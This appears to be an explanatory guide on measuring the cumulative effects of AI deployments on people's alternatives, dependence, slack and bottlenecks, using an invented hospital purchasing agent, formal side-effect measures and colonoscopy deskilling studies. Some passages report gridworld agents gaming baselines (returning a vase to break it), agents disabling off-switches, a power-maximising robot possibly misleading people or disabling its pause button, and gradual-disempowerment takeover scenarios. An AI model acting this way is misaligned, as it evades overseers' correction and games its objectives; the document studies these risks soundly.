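# Checking what an AI system's actions add up to: alternatives, dependence, slack, bottlenecks and tipping points

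## What is a trajectory-level check, and why is it not enough to judge actions one by one?

AI agents are programs built around a language model that plan a task, act on it through software tools, take in the result and repeat. Organisations use them to answer customers, process documents and write code. Most safety tests for agents judge what happens within a single task, such as whether the agent leaked a password or deleted the wrong files. A trajectory-level check tests the combined effect of many actions on the people and institutions around the system, which can be bad even when every action was fine. Such a check can cover five changes. People may have fewer alternatives, depend more on the system, run short of reserves, lose control of a step that everything must pass through, or cross a point that is hard to come back from.

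### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a group of six hospitals installs an AI agent to buy its gloves, catheters, infusion sets and several thousand other supplies. The group needs about 5,000 orders a month. Before the agent, 14 buyers placed them by hand, and two trainers taught new buyers. The agent has to choose suppliers from an approved list, stay within budget and get the goods delivered on time, and it does. Over 18 months it places about 90,000 orders, and the auditors could read every one and find none they would have refused.

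Meanwhile, the agent favours the suppliers with the best prices, so the rest win fewer orders and some stop bidding. It places smaller, more frequent orders to save on storage, so the hospitals hold less stock. Buyers retire or move on, and the group does not replace them because there is little left for them to do. The trainers leave too. In month 10, the committee that vets suppliers hands that job to the agent because it handles the paperwork faster. Then, in month 18, a software fault takes the agent offline for two days, and the three remaining buyers can place only about 25 of the 250 orders the hospitals need each day.

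| The invented hospital group | Before the agent | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers able to deliver within a week at a bearable price | 60 | 22 |
| Orders that staff can place by hand in a working day | 250 | 25 |
| Days of stock on the shelves | 24 | 9 |
| Control of the approved-supplier list | Committee | Agent |
| People who can train a new buyer | 2 | 0 |

Cancelling any one of the 90,000 orders would leave the right-hand column unchanged, so an auditor who checks them one at a time has no order to reject.

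Real cases of slow accumulation are smaller and messier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, includes a vending business run by Anthropic's model Claude. Over three weeks, customers talked Claude into giveaways and zero prices until the business went broke. A reviewer might well have objected to some of those giveaways individually. In an entry closer to the hospital case, permission that a user gave for one purpose gradually stretches to cover others.

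### One run, one deployment, one sector

The example can be viewed at three scales. A run is the record of one task from start to finish: a stock alert, a search for offers, an order and a confirmation. The deployment is the whole 18 months in one hospital group. The sector is perhaps forty hospital groups whose agents have all settled on the same glove factory.

Here, "trajectory" means the course of a deployment over weeks to years, including both the system's actions and the state of the people and institutions around it. In papers on agent safety, the word usually means a single run. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes trajectory-level benchmarks as examining the agent's "complete execution trace", and *ATBench* (2026) uses a prompt that has a language model read one run and label it safe or unsafe. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 simulated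 runs in which risk builds up turn by turn, and the best of 16 models stopped the run at the right time and for the right reason in only 40.74 percent of them. These methods look beyond single steps, but they assess each task separately, so the purchasing agent would pass 90,000 times.

A long time series is not necessarily a trajectory in this sense. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates interactions with a language model for their potential to disempower the user. The share with mild potential to distort the user's picture of reality trended upward, reaching about 5 percent of the sample by November 2025. But each data point pools separate interactions, so the trend doesn't show whether any one person or workplace is worse off than before.

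The span also affects who can check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much common governance binds them, from a single organisation that controls every agent, through several organisations under shared rules, to open environments with no central authority. The further along that scale a system is, the less any one organisation can do alone. Similarly, one hospital group can examine its own shelves and staff but can't see those of the other thirty-nine, and the problem with the glove factory appears only when someone looks at all forty together.

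There is little sector-level evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that when agents replace people, their actions are often more correlated because the agents have had similar training. It also describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" as of March 2026.

### The five properties

Each of the five can change while the other four stay the same. We can see this by going back to the hospital group as it was before the agent and changing one thing at a time.

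An *alternative* is a course of action that people could still take with a cost and delay they can bear. If the agent sends all its orders to 22 suppliers and the other 38 stop serving the group, the group has fewer alternatives, even though it may still have 14 practised buyers, full shelves and a committee that vets the suppliers.

*Dependence* is the loss people would suffer if someone withdrew the system, given the substitutes and skills they have left. Suppose all 60 suppliers stay, but the buyers fall out of practice, so that ordering by phone now takes three times as long and costs 8 percent more. The group has as much choice as before while the agent runs, but it would lose more if the agent stopped.

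Stock is the clearest example of *slack*, which is spare time, attention, money, staff or capacity that lets people absorb a surprise or correct an error. An agent that orders smaller lots more often can cut stock from 24 days to 9 while the group keeps all its suppliers and buyers, and nobody would notice on an ordinary day.

A *bottleneck* is a step, resource or decision that an outcome requires and that has no ready substitute. The approved list is one, since a supplier that is not on it gets no orders. Control of the list can pass from the committee to the agent in an afternoon. If the committee could take the work back the next morning, the group's dependence on the agent has hardly changed, but until then no new supplier can sell to the hospitals unless the agent approves it.

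Last, a *tipping point* is a level beyond which a change feeds itself, so that undoing its cause no longer undoes the change. The group needs at least one of its two trainers to replace the buyers it loses, and one is barely enough. The trainers place no orders, so if the group let both go, the other four readings would be the same the next morning. But each departure would then leave more work for the remaining buyers, who would leave sooner as a result, and switching off the agent would only add to their load.

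Alternatives and dependence are the easiest to confuse. Some formal measures of harm track only whether a given state of the world is still reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that such a measure registers no change when a state stays reachable but only through somebody else's actions. The paper prefers *empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, which is roughly how much knowing the person's choices helps you predict what happens next. A hospital group with 60 suppliers but no working buyers on its staff scores well on reachability and badly on empowerment.

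### Baseline and reversibility

A fall from 60 suppliers to 22 is hard to interpret without a *baseline*, a course of events to compare with the observed trajectory. Suppose a neighbouring hospital group with no agent also started with 60 suppliers and now has 40, because the wholesalers have been merging. The first group has lost 38 suppliers and its neighbour has lost 20, so the agent may have caused only the difference of 18. Even that figure is wrong if the agent's orders kept the neighbour's suppliers in business or drove them out of it.

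*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper about a person who takes advice from an AI system, pins the baseline to the start. Its index, in simplified notation, is

D(t) = V₀ − E[V(t)]

where V₀ is what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser, and E[V(t)] is the expected value of how the person actually carries on at time t, scored by the goals the person had at the beginning. A positive D means that the person is doing worse than they could have done alone. Keeping the original goals prevents the adviser from improving its score by changing what the person wants. The price of a frozen baseline is that the world moves. For the hospitals it would charge the wholesalers' mergers to the agent.

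*Reversibility* is how fully people could restore an earlier state once they had decided to, how long that would take and what it would cost. A trajectory can be hard to reverse even when each action in it is easy to reverse. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which models risk within a single run, grades the agent's cumulative actions as fully reversible, partially reversible or irreversible. Most purchase orders would count as fully reversible, since a clerk can cancel one before the van leaves. But cancelling orders would not bring back a buyer who has retired. Slow recovery does not always mean a tipping point, either. The group could pay to refill its shelves in a month or so, while rebuilding a purchasing team from three people might take years.

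Delegation is also less worrying when it can be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital group that hands over all its purchasing but could take it back by next quarter has made a management decision, perhaps a good one. But the means of taking back control can decay unnoticed. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US policy research institute RAND, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives two everyday reasons: people may no longer have the skills, and once AI is part of many decision-making structures, removing it becomes costly and complex. He adds a third for a more distant future, in which AI systems hold the power and would have to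 hand it back.

### Where the concern comes from

The idea that a well-behaved system could still leave people in a weaker position is older than today's agents. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) already applied it to systems that do what humans intend. Most later work takes up the version that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in January 2025, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions can run with less human participation and have less reason to respond to human wishes. A shift in one area then speeds up the others. For example, firms that no longer need staff can press governments for rules that suit them.

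Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think the loss of human influence could be permanent and might even end in extinction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates their more modest priorities for researchers, which bear directly on monitoring: telling helpful augmentation apart from the displacement of human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring whether interventions work. It also calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment clearly, at least for military systems. A check on one hospital group cannot confirm or refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument about mechanisms, but it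 can show whether one small part of the argument holds in that group.

*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, hypothesizes that an agent's actions over a long interaction can move its surroundings into risky states, and that the agent may become more likely to act riskily in those states. The paper describes this with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state.

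In a variant of the hospital example with invented numbers, the agent makes a risky purchase in 1 percent of its orders when shelves are full and in 10 percent when they are short. If shelves are short 5 percent of the time, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent. If the agent's own thrift runs the stock down until shelves are short 40 percent of the time, the rate becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 percent, more than three times as high, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. A test with full shelves would still measure 1 percent.

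The workshop paper reports that the effect occurred in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring. The experiment covered one setting and only the turns of an interaction, so it doesn't show whether the effect builds over months in a working organisation.

### No scheming required

All of these checks apply whether or not the system is scheming, meaning that it behaves well while pursuing hidden aims. The purchasing agent followed its instructions, and the buyers had nothing to do because it did the job well. "Every individual move to delegate a decision to AI might make perfect sense," Boudreaux says in the RAND interview, but he adds that thousands or millions of such moves can leave no human really deciding anything.

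*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, people who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own case and also add a little to what the community knows. When advice from an AI agent replaces that effort, the community loses this contribution. As a result, according to MIT's summary of the research, modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit, while very accurate AI does net harm.

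*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) arrives there by another route. Its payoff from delegating, when n people do so, is

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

with P(n) for the success rate, C for the cost in effort and r for the gain from each further adopter. Delegation lowers C, so it pays at first. Past some level of adoption P(n) begins to fall, because errors spread while people lose the ability to spot them. With invented values of C = 0.5 and r = 0.01, ten adopters at a success rate of 0.9 each get 1.9. Fifty adopters at 0.6 each get 1.7, even though the gain from company has grown fivefold. Both models are theory and show only that the outcome needs no bad intent; how often it happens is a matter for measurement.

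The field is weakest at measurement. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and propose some of their own, based on which groups can settle a decision. Methods for monitoring deployed AI in general are not much better established. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, found repeated calls for guidance on methods as basic as field studies and incident monitoring. If the auditors at the hospital group decided to look beyond single orders, they would have no accepted standard and would have to choose their own measures for each property.

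## How can one tell whether an AI system is narrowing people's alternatives?

By month 18, only 22 of the invented hospital group's 60 approved suppliers can deliver within a week at an affordable price. All 60 could still be on the list, so an auditor who only counted names would miss the loss. If the auditor asked the three remaining buyers whom they would call on the day the agent failed, they might name only nine. A check on alternatives has to count the suppliers that are usable and the ones buyers can name, because a ward running out of catheters can't rely on a supplier that is too slow, too expensive or unknown.

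Collecting both numbers takes some work but doesn't require a theory. The auditor can ask a random sample of listed suppliers for a firm quote with a delivery date, and can ask the buyers, away from the agent's screen, what they would do if the usual source failed. A supplier is also a lost option if nobody on the staff remembers how to order from it, or if it never gets onto the list, which is agenda control in Moon and Boudreaux's model.

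### Counting suppliers

The simplest measure of variety is the effective number of alternatives:

N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is one supplier's share of the orders. Three suppliers with a third each give exactly 3. Suppose three firms sell the group its infusion sets, and under the agent their shares move from 60, 20 and 20 percent to 95, 2.5 and 2.5 percent. The sum of squares rises from 0.44 to about 0.90, so the effective number falls from 2.27 to 1.11. Competition authorities use the same sum, under the name Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to judge how concentrated a market is.

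The index is based only on where the orders went, so the group may not have lost any alternatives even though the index fell from a little over two suppliers to barely more than one. The two small firms may have full warehouses and be glad of more business, in which case the group still has three alternatives and prefers one. The index can also miss a real loss of alternatives, since the shares could stay at 60, 20 and 20 while both smaller firms came to rely on the largest one's factory. An auditor can compute the index from purchase records every week, and a sharp fall is a good reason to start asking for quotes.

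Suppose the auditor uses the quotes to estimate the group's chance of achieving each of three aims it might have, if it tried. The chance of buying the usual sets within budget was 0.9 before the agent and still is. The chance of replacing the largest supplier within a week has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of switching to a kind of set that supplier doesn't make has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1. The mean drop across the three aims is 0.33. If the small firms had kept their warehouses full, the last two chances would have stayed near 0.8 and 0.7, but the effective number would still have been 1.11.

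### Relative reachability: where can people still get to?

Researchers developed two of the best-known formal measures of lost options to stop reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, from damaging things that their designers had forgotten to mention. One approach was to penalize the agents for closing off options, and an auditor can use the same calculations without training anything.

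Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of one state of the world from another:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount of at most 1, and the maximum is over all possible plans. With γ at 0.9 a week, a state one week away scores 0.9, a state five weeks away scores 0.59, and a state nobody can get to scores 0. Relative reachability then compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

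d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The formula averages how much harder each state x in the set S has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum.

In a simple example, there are four states, each with a different supplier delivering, and at the baseline each state can be reached in a week. Now the second supplier needs five weeks' notice and the third has closed. The losses for the four states are 0, 0.31, 0.9 and 0, which average 0.30. With γ set to 1, meaning no discounting, the longer notice period has no effect, so only the closed supplier counts and the average loss is 0.25. Discounting therefore makes the measure reflect how long each option takes to reach as well as whether it can be reached at all.

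Krakovna and colleagues tested a relative reachability penalty in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares on which a simulated agent moves. On one board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it to a place where the agent can still move it. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because either push made an exact return impossible and so received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because it made more states unreachable, and the agent learned to take the longer path.

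Computing the exact measure requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead. The hospital group, for example, might list twenty situations it could want to get back to and estimate what it would take to return to each.

### Attainable utility: what else could people still do?

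Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with aims. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions besides its real task and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for aim i after taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is divided by a scale, such as the sum of the Q-values under inaction, and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the result. If the hospital group's three chances are used as Q-values, and the earlier chances are the values for doing nothing, the penalty is 1.0 and the scale is 2.4. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, this reduces a task reward of 1 by 0.28.

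Turner and colleagues chose the extra aims at random and tested agents on five boards, each with a tempting side effect: cornering a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, saving a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. A version of their method that planned ahead with a perfect model of the board passed all five. An ordinary learner failed three, and relative reachability failed the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the baseline and to how theirs counts gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices. As few as five random aims were enough to prevent side effects, which they take to suggest that an agent able to do one thing tends to be able to do many others.

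An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost every aim. A penalty that counts only lost abilities would not discourage this, so gains must count too. An auditor has a similar reason to look more closely when the system itself becomes able to do more.

However, the Q-values in these experiments measure what the agent can achieve, so they would not reflect a loss that fell only on the staff. To detect such a loss, the auditor has to include the staff's aims and their chances of achieving them.

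### Empowerment: how much difference can people make?

Empowerment, the mutual information between someone's actions and the states that follow, does take the person's side. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced it in 2005, used the maximum over all ways of choosing actions:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the later state. If each action always has the same result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Sixty suppliers give 5.9 bits and 22 give 4.5. E is lower when actions have unreliable results. A buyer with two suppliers has 1 bit if every order reaches the right firm, 0.53 bits if one in ten goes to the wrong firm, and 0 if half do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint on what makes something an agent, counts only sequences of actions that fit within a starting budget, which comes closer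 to measuring the options people can afford.

The formula for empowerment doesn't take into account what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an assistant could behave towards a person with four possible goals and three moves. In the first, the assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches that don't matter. In the second, it freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. Empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and about 3.7 in the second, so an assistant that maximised it would block all four goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can also stay the same when a system removes one option and adds another, even if the lost option was the one people cared about.

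Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a figure that a monitor could compute from interaction logs. It needs the number of candidate goals N, the share P of sessions in which people got what they were after, and the average number K of candidate goals that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone was after them:

d = P · log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q)), with q = K/N

The quantity d is a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens. Suppose there are four candidate goals and the average session satisfies 1.2 of them, so q is 0.3. If 90 percent of users get what they want, d is 1.15 bits out of a possible 2, but it falls to 0.13 bits if only 50 percent do.

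The figure can be misleading. If no user ever gets what they want and K is unchanged, d goes back up to 0.51, because the output of a system that reliably delivers the wrong thing still indicates what people asked for. The monitor therefore has to check that P is above q before interpreting d. It also needs to know what each user wanted, which ordinary logs seldom record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on the figure, since that would corrupt the figure.

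The support so far comes from mathematics and simulation. In 1,000 random simulated environments of 50 states each, the same state was best by both empowerment and goal revelation 57.8 percent of the time. According to the paper, Anthropic's model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under one author's direction, so the proofs are worth checking independently.

### Human power: what can people achieve, given what they know?

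In August 2025, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that tries to cover the options people know about and can handle. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The estimate allows for what the person can expect of the AI system, what they believe about other people, and how often they act from habit or choose badly. Then

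W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

with the exponent ζ set to 2. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50 percent each, scores log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. For the hospital group's three aims, the sum falls from 1.94 to 0.98 and W from 0.96 bits to −0.03. In effect the group has gone from about two dependable goals to one.

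A longer menu can reduce power. If each option serves a different goal and people pick the right one less reliably as the menu grows, the best number of options is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β describes how reliably the person picks what serves their goal. With β at 3, the best menu has 19 options. A buyer facing 60 suppliers would then pick the right one only 25 percent of the time, which gives 1.95 bits, while a list of 19 raises this to 53 percent and 2.40 bits. If time pressure cut β to 2, the best list would have about six names. So an agent that shortens the list may be helping, provided that it drops the right names and that people can still get at the rest.

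Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a single gridworld. A simulated human stood behind a locked door, and a robot that did not know where the human wanted to go learned to maximise the human's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one layout, one simulated human and one obvious obstacle. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people.

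A high score does not guarantee good conduct either. According to Heitzig and Potham's own analysis, a robot that maximised the metric might mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped those people reach their goals, or disable its pause button if it considered itself very empowering.

Their follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives simpler formulas from stated axioms. It leaves scalable estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper.

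### Outside toy worlds

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas outside gridworlds, though mostly to build or restrain agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used a penalty modelled on attainable utility to restrain agents on software-repair tasks and in text games, and reports that violations stayed close to their target rates. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, so it doesn't directly measure anyone's options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a language-model assistant whose user accepts or rejects the text it suggests. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from text records, but it measures the agent's own influence.

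Helping one person can also disempower another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of computer-generated environments.

None of these experiments counted the ideas, products or suppliers people considered with and without an AI assistant, so they can't show that assistance narrows what people consider. A hospital group could make that comparison by giving half its buyers the agent's shortlist and the other half a plain catalogue, then asking all of them to list every supplier they would consider. It would need to count both how many suppliers each buyer names and how many different suppliers each half names in total. Buyers with the shortlist might each name as many suppliers as buyers with the catalogue but all name the same ones, so the group as a whole would consider fewer suppliers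 even though no single buyer did.

### Compared with what?

The hospital group's loss of 0.33 was measured against a baseline, the state before the agent acted. Krakovna and colleagues built small worlds to show the problems a badly chosen baseline can cause. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Compared with the starting state, when the sushi was whole, the customer's meal counts as damage, so agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty learned to take the sushi off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Several agents used an inaction baseline, the world where the agent never acts and the vase breaks. They collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

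The remedy was to compare each action with skipping only that action. With this *stepwise* baseline, both penalties avoided both faults. For an auditor, though, it is about the worst choice. Suppose the purchasing agent sends an order to the largest supplier. If it had skipped the order, the two small firms would still have received nothing, so by this comparison the order took no alternatives away from the group. The comparison can show no loss for each of 90,000 orders while both firms close for lack of business.

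The auditor needs a baseline that covers the whole deployment, and the choice of baseline can change the verdict. The table adds two invented baselines to the hospital example. The first is inaction, where the buyers keep ordering by hand, overspend more often, and still lose most of their alternatives because the wholesalers are merging. The second is the best available substitute, a rival agent that reserves 30 percent of orders for smaller firms.

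| Chance of success | With the agent, month 18 | Starting state | Inaction | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the usual sets within budget | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Replace the largest supplier within a week | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Switch to a kind of set it doesn't make | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean loss against this baseline | – | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

If the group had agreed to investigate any loss above 0.2, the agent would fail when compared with the starting state or the substitute, but pass when compared with inaction. The mergers account for the gap between the starting state and inaction. The comparison with the substitute is the most useful for a decision, because it shows whether the managers could have kept the savings without losing the suppliers. It is also the easiest to rig, since a vendor can always name a worse competitor. Counting gains as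 well as losses, as Turner and colleagues do, would raise the inaction figure from 0.07 to 0.13, because the agent has made it easier to stay within budget.

Inaction also becomes a worse baseline over time. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless. Similarly, once the hospital group has let its buyers go, a month without the agent would mean empty shelves, and almost anything the agent does looks good by comparison. The auditor should therefore estimate what would happen without the agent while the buyers are still there to ask.

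### Commitments that close options on purpose

Useful commitments close options too. A hospital group that signs a two-year contract gives up other suppliers in return for a discount and guaranteed delivery, and a monitor that flagged every such contract would be unwelcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty for closing options from the task reward, so that the agent still breaks the eggs but avoids breaking a vase in its path. This works in training, where someone has set the size of both the reward and the penalty, but an auditor has no agreed way to weigh a discount against a lost supplier.

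It makes more sense to give more weight to options that are hard to reopen. The theoretical paper *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and the weights can also reflect how hard an option is to reopen. Suppose the hospital group could restore both of its lost chances with a fortnight of paperwork, and the auditor gives each a weight of 0.1. The mean loss against the starting state then shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03. If a supplier had to rebuild a production line to restore them, and the auditor gave each a weight of 0.9, the loss would be 0.30.

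Some commitments may even count as a gain. Suppose the group can get any of three kinds of infusion set, each with a 50 percent chance of arriving on time, and then signs a contract that guarantees one kind and rules out the other two. Heitzig and Potham's metric, which squares each probability and adds the results, rises from 0.75 to 1. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, it falls from 1.5 to 1. The contract counts as a gain only if the exponent is above about 1.58, so the result depends on how much the group values reliability relative to breadth. The hospitals should decide that before anyone looks at the readings.

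An option can also become harder to reopen over time. A supplier can restart a production line that has stood idle for a month, but if it has sold the machines for scrap, the hospitals will have to wait for a new line.

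## How is dependence on an AI system measured, and what has been found?

Dependence on a system is what people would lose if someone withdrew it. The direct way to measure this is to go without the system for a while. Because that is inconvenient, people may measure something related instead.

### Five things people call dependence

People who say they depend on an AI system may mean any of five things, each of which needs its own measure.

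| Condition | In the purchasing office | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | The agent places nearly all of the 5,000 monthly orders | Usage logs |
| Over-reliance | A buyer approves the wrong catheter, though she would have picked the right one herself | Planted errors |
| Lost skill | A buyer takes twice as long over an order by hand as she used to | Timed tests without the agent |
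| Emotional attachment | A buyer is upset when an update changes the agent's manner | Interviews, and reactions when a product changes |
| Switching cost | Moving the supplier records to a rival agent would take four months | Quotes and trial migrations |

Usage is the easiest of these to record, but it is a poor guide to dependence. Suppose two hospital groups each send 95 percent of their orders through an agent. The first group's buyers have stayed in practice and could place 240 of the 250 daily orders by hand, while the second group's could place only 25. Their usage logs would be identical, but without the agent the first group would fall 10 orders a day short and the second 225. Light use can also hide dependence. A third group that opens its agent once a month, to renew a blood-products contract that nobody on the staff understands any more, has a serious problem despite using the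 agent so little.

### What the loss is made of

The loss on withdrawal has two parts, which an auditor should report separately:

L = A − U = (A − B) + (B − U)

A is how well people do with the system, U is how well they do without it now, and B is how well they did before they had it. The first bracket is what the system has added, and the second is how far unaided performance has fallen.

The purchasing agent places 250 orders a day. The staff used to place 250 and can now place only 25, so L is 225, all of it from the decline in what the staff can do. In another office, an agent might raise output from 250 orders a day to 475 while the staff remain able to place 250. L is again 225, but if that agent fails, output returns to its original level of 250. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement of B from before the system arrived, or a comparable group that never used it.

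### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Some of the most direct evidence on professional skill comes from colonoscopy. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then randomly assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, so doctors who used AI on some days worked unaided on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool was introduced,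 and in 22.4 percent of unaided examinations (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of 6.0 points is 1.6 to 10.5.

The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

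A Norwegian trial came closer to a withdrawal test, in which people work without the system for a planned period. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, with AI, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result. After adjustment, neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly worse in the last phase than in the first.

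Putting the raw rates from both studies into the formula gives the following, in percent for the rates and percentage points for the rest.

| Group | Before AI (B) | With AI (A) | Unaided after exposure (U) | Loss on withdrawal (A − U) | Added by AI (A − B) | Unaided decline (B − U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
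| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 3.2 | 7.6 | −4.4 |

The two countries' rates count different things, so only the differences within a row are meaningful. Of the gains and declines in the last two columns, the studies found only the Polish decline and the gain among inexperienced Norwegians to be statistically significant.

In the Polish row, doctors did 2.9 points better with AI than without it after the tool arrived, but they did no better with it than they had done on their own the autumn before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit in the same way, if the doctors in those trials had also become worse at unaided examinations.

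Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why the Norwegian doctors' performance did not decline. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń's team suspects that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention seems more plausible than a loss of skill within three months among doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience.

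The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They also had well over a year to improve with practice, which could hide a decline. Pedersen's team raises the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

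The evidence is thin elsewhere in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI.

### People who are still learning

Students and trainees have less skill to lose, but they may fail to acquire it. Because they should be improving anyway, researchers compare them with people who learned without AI rather than with their own past performance.

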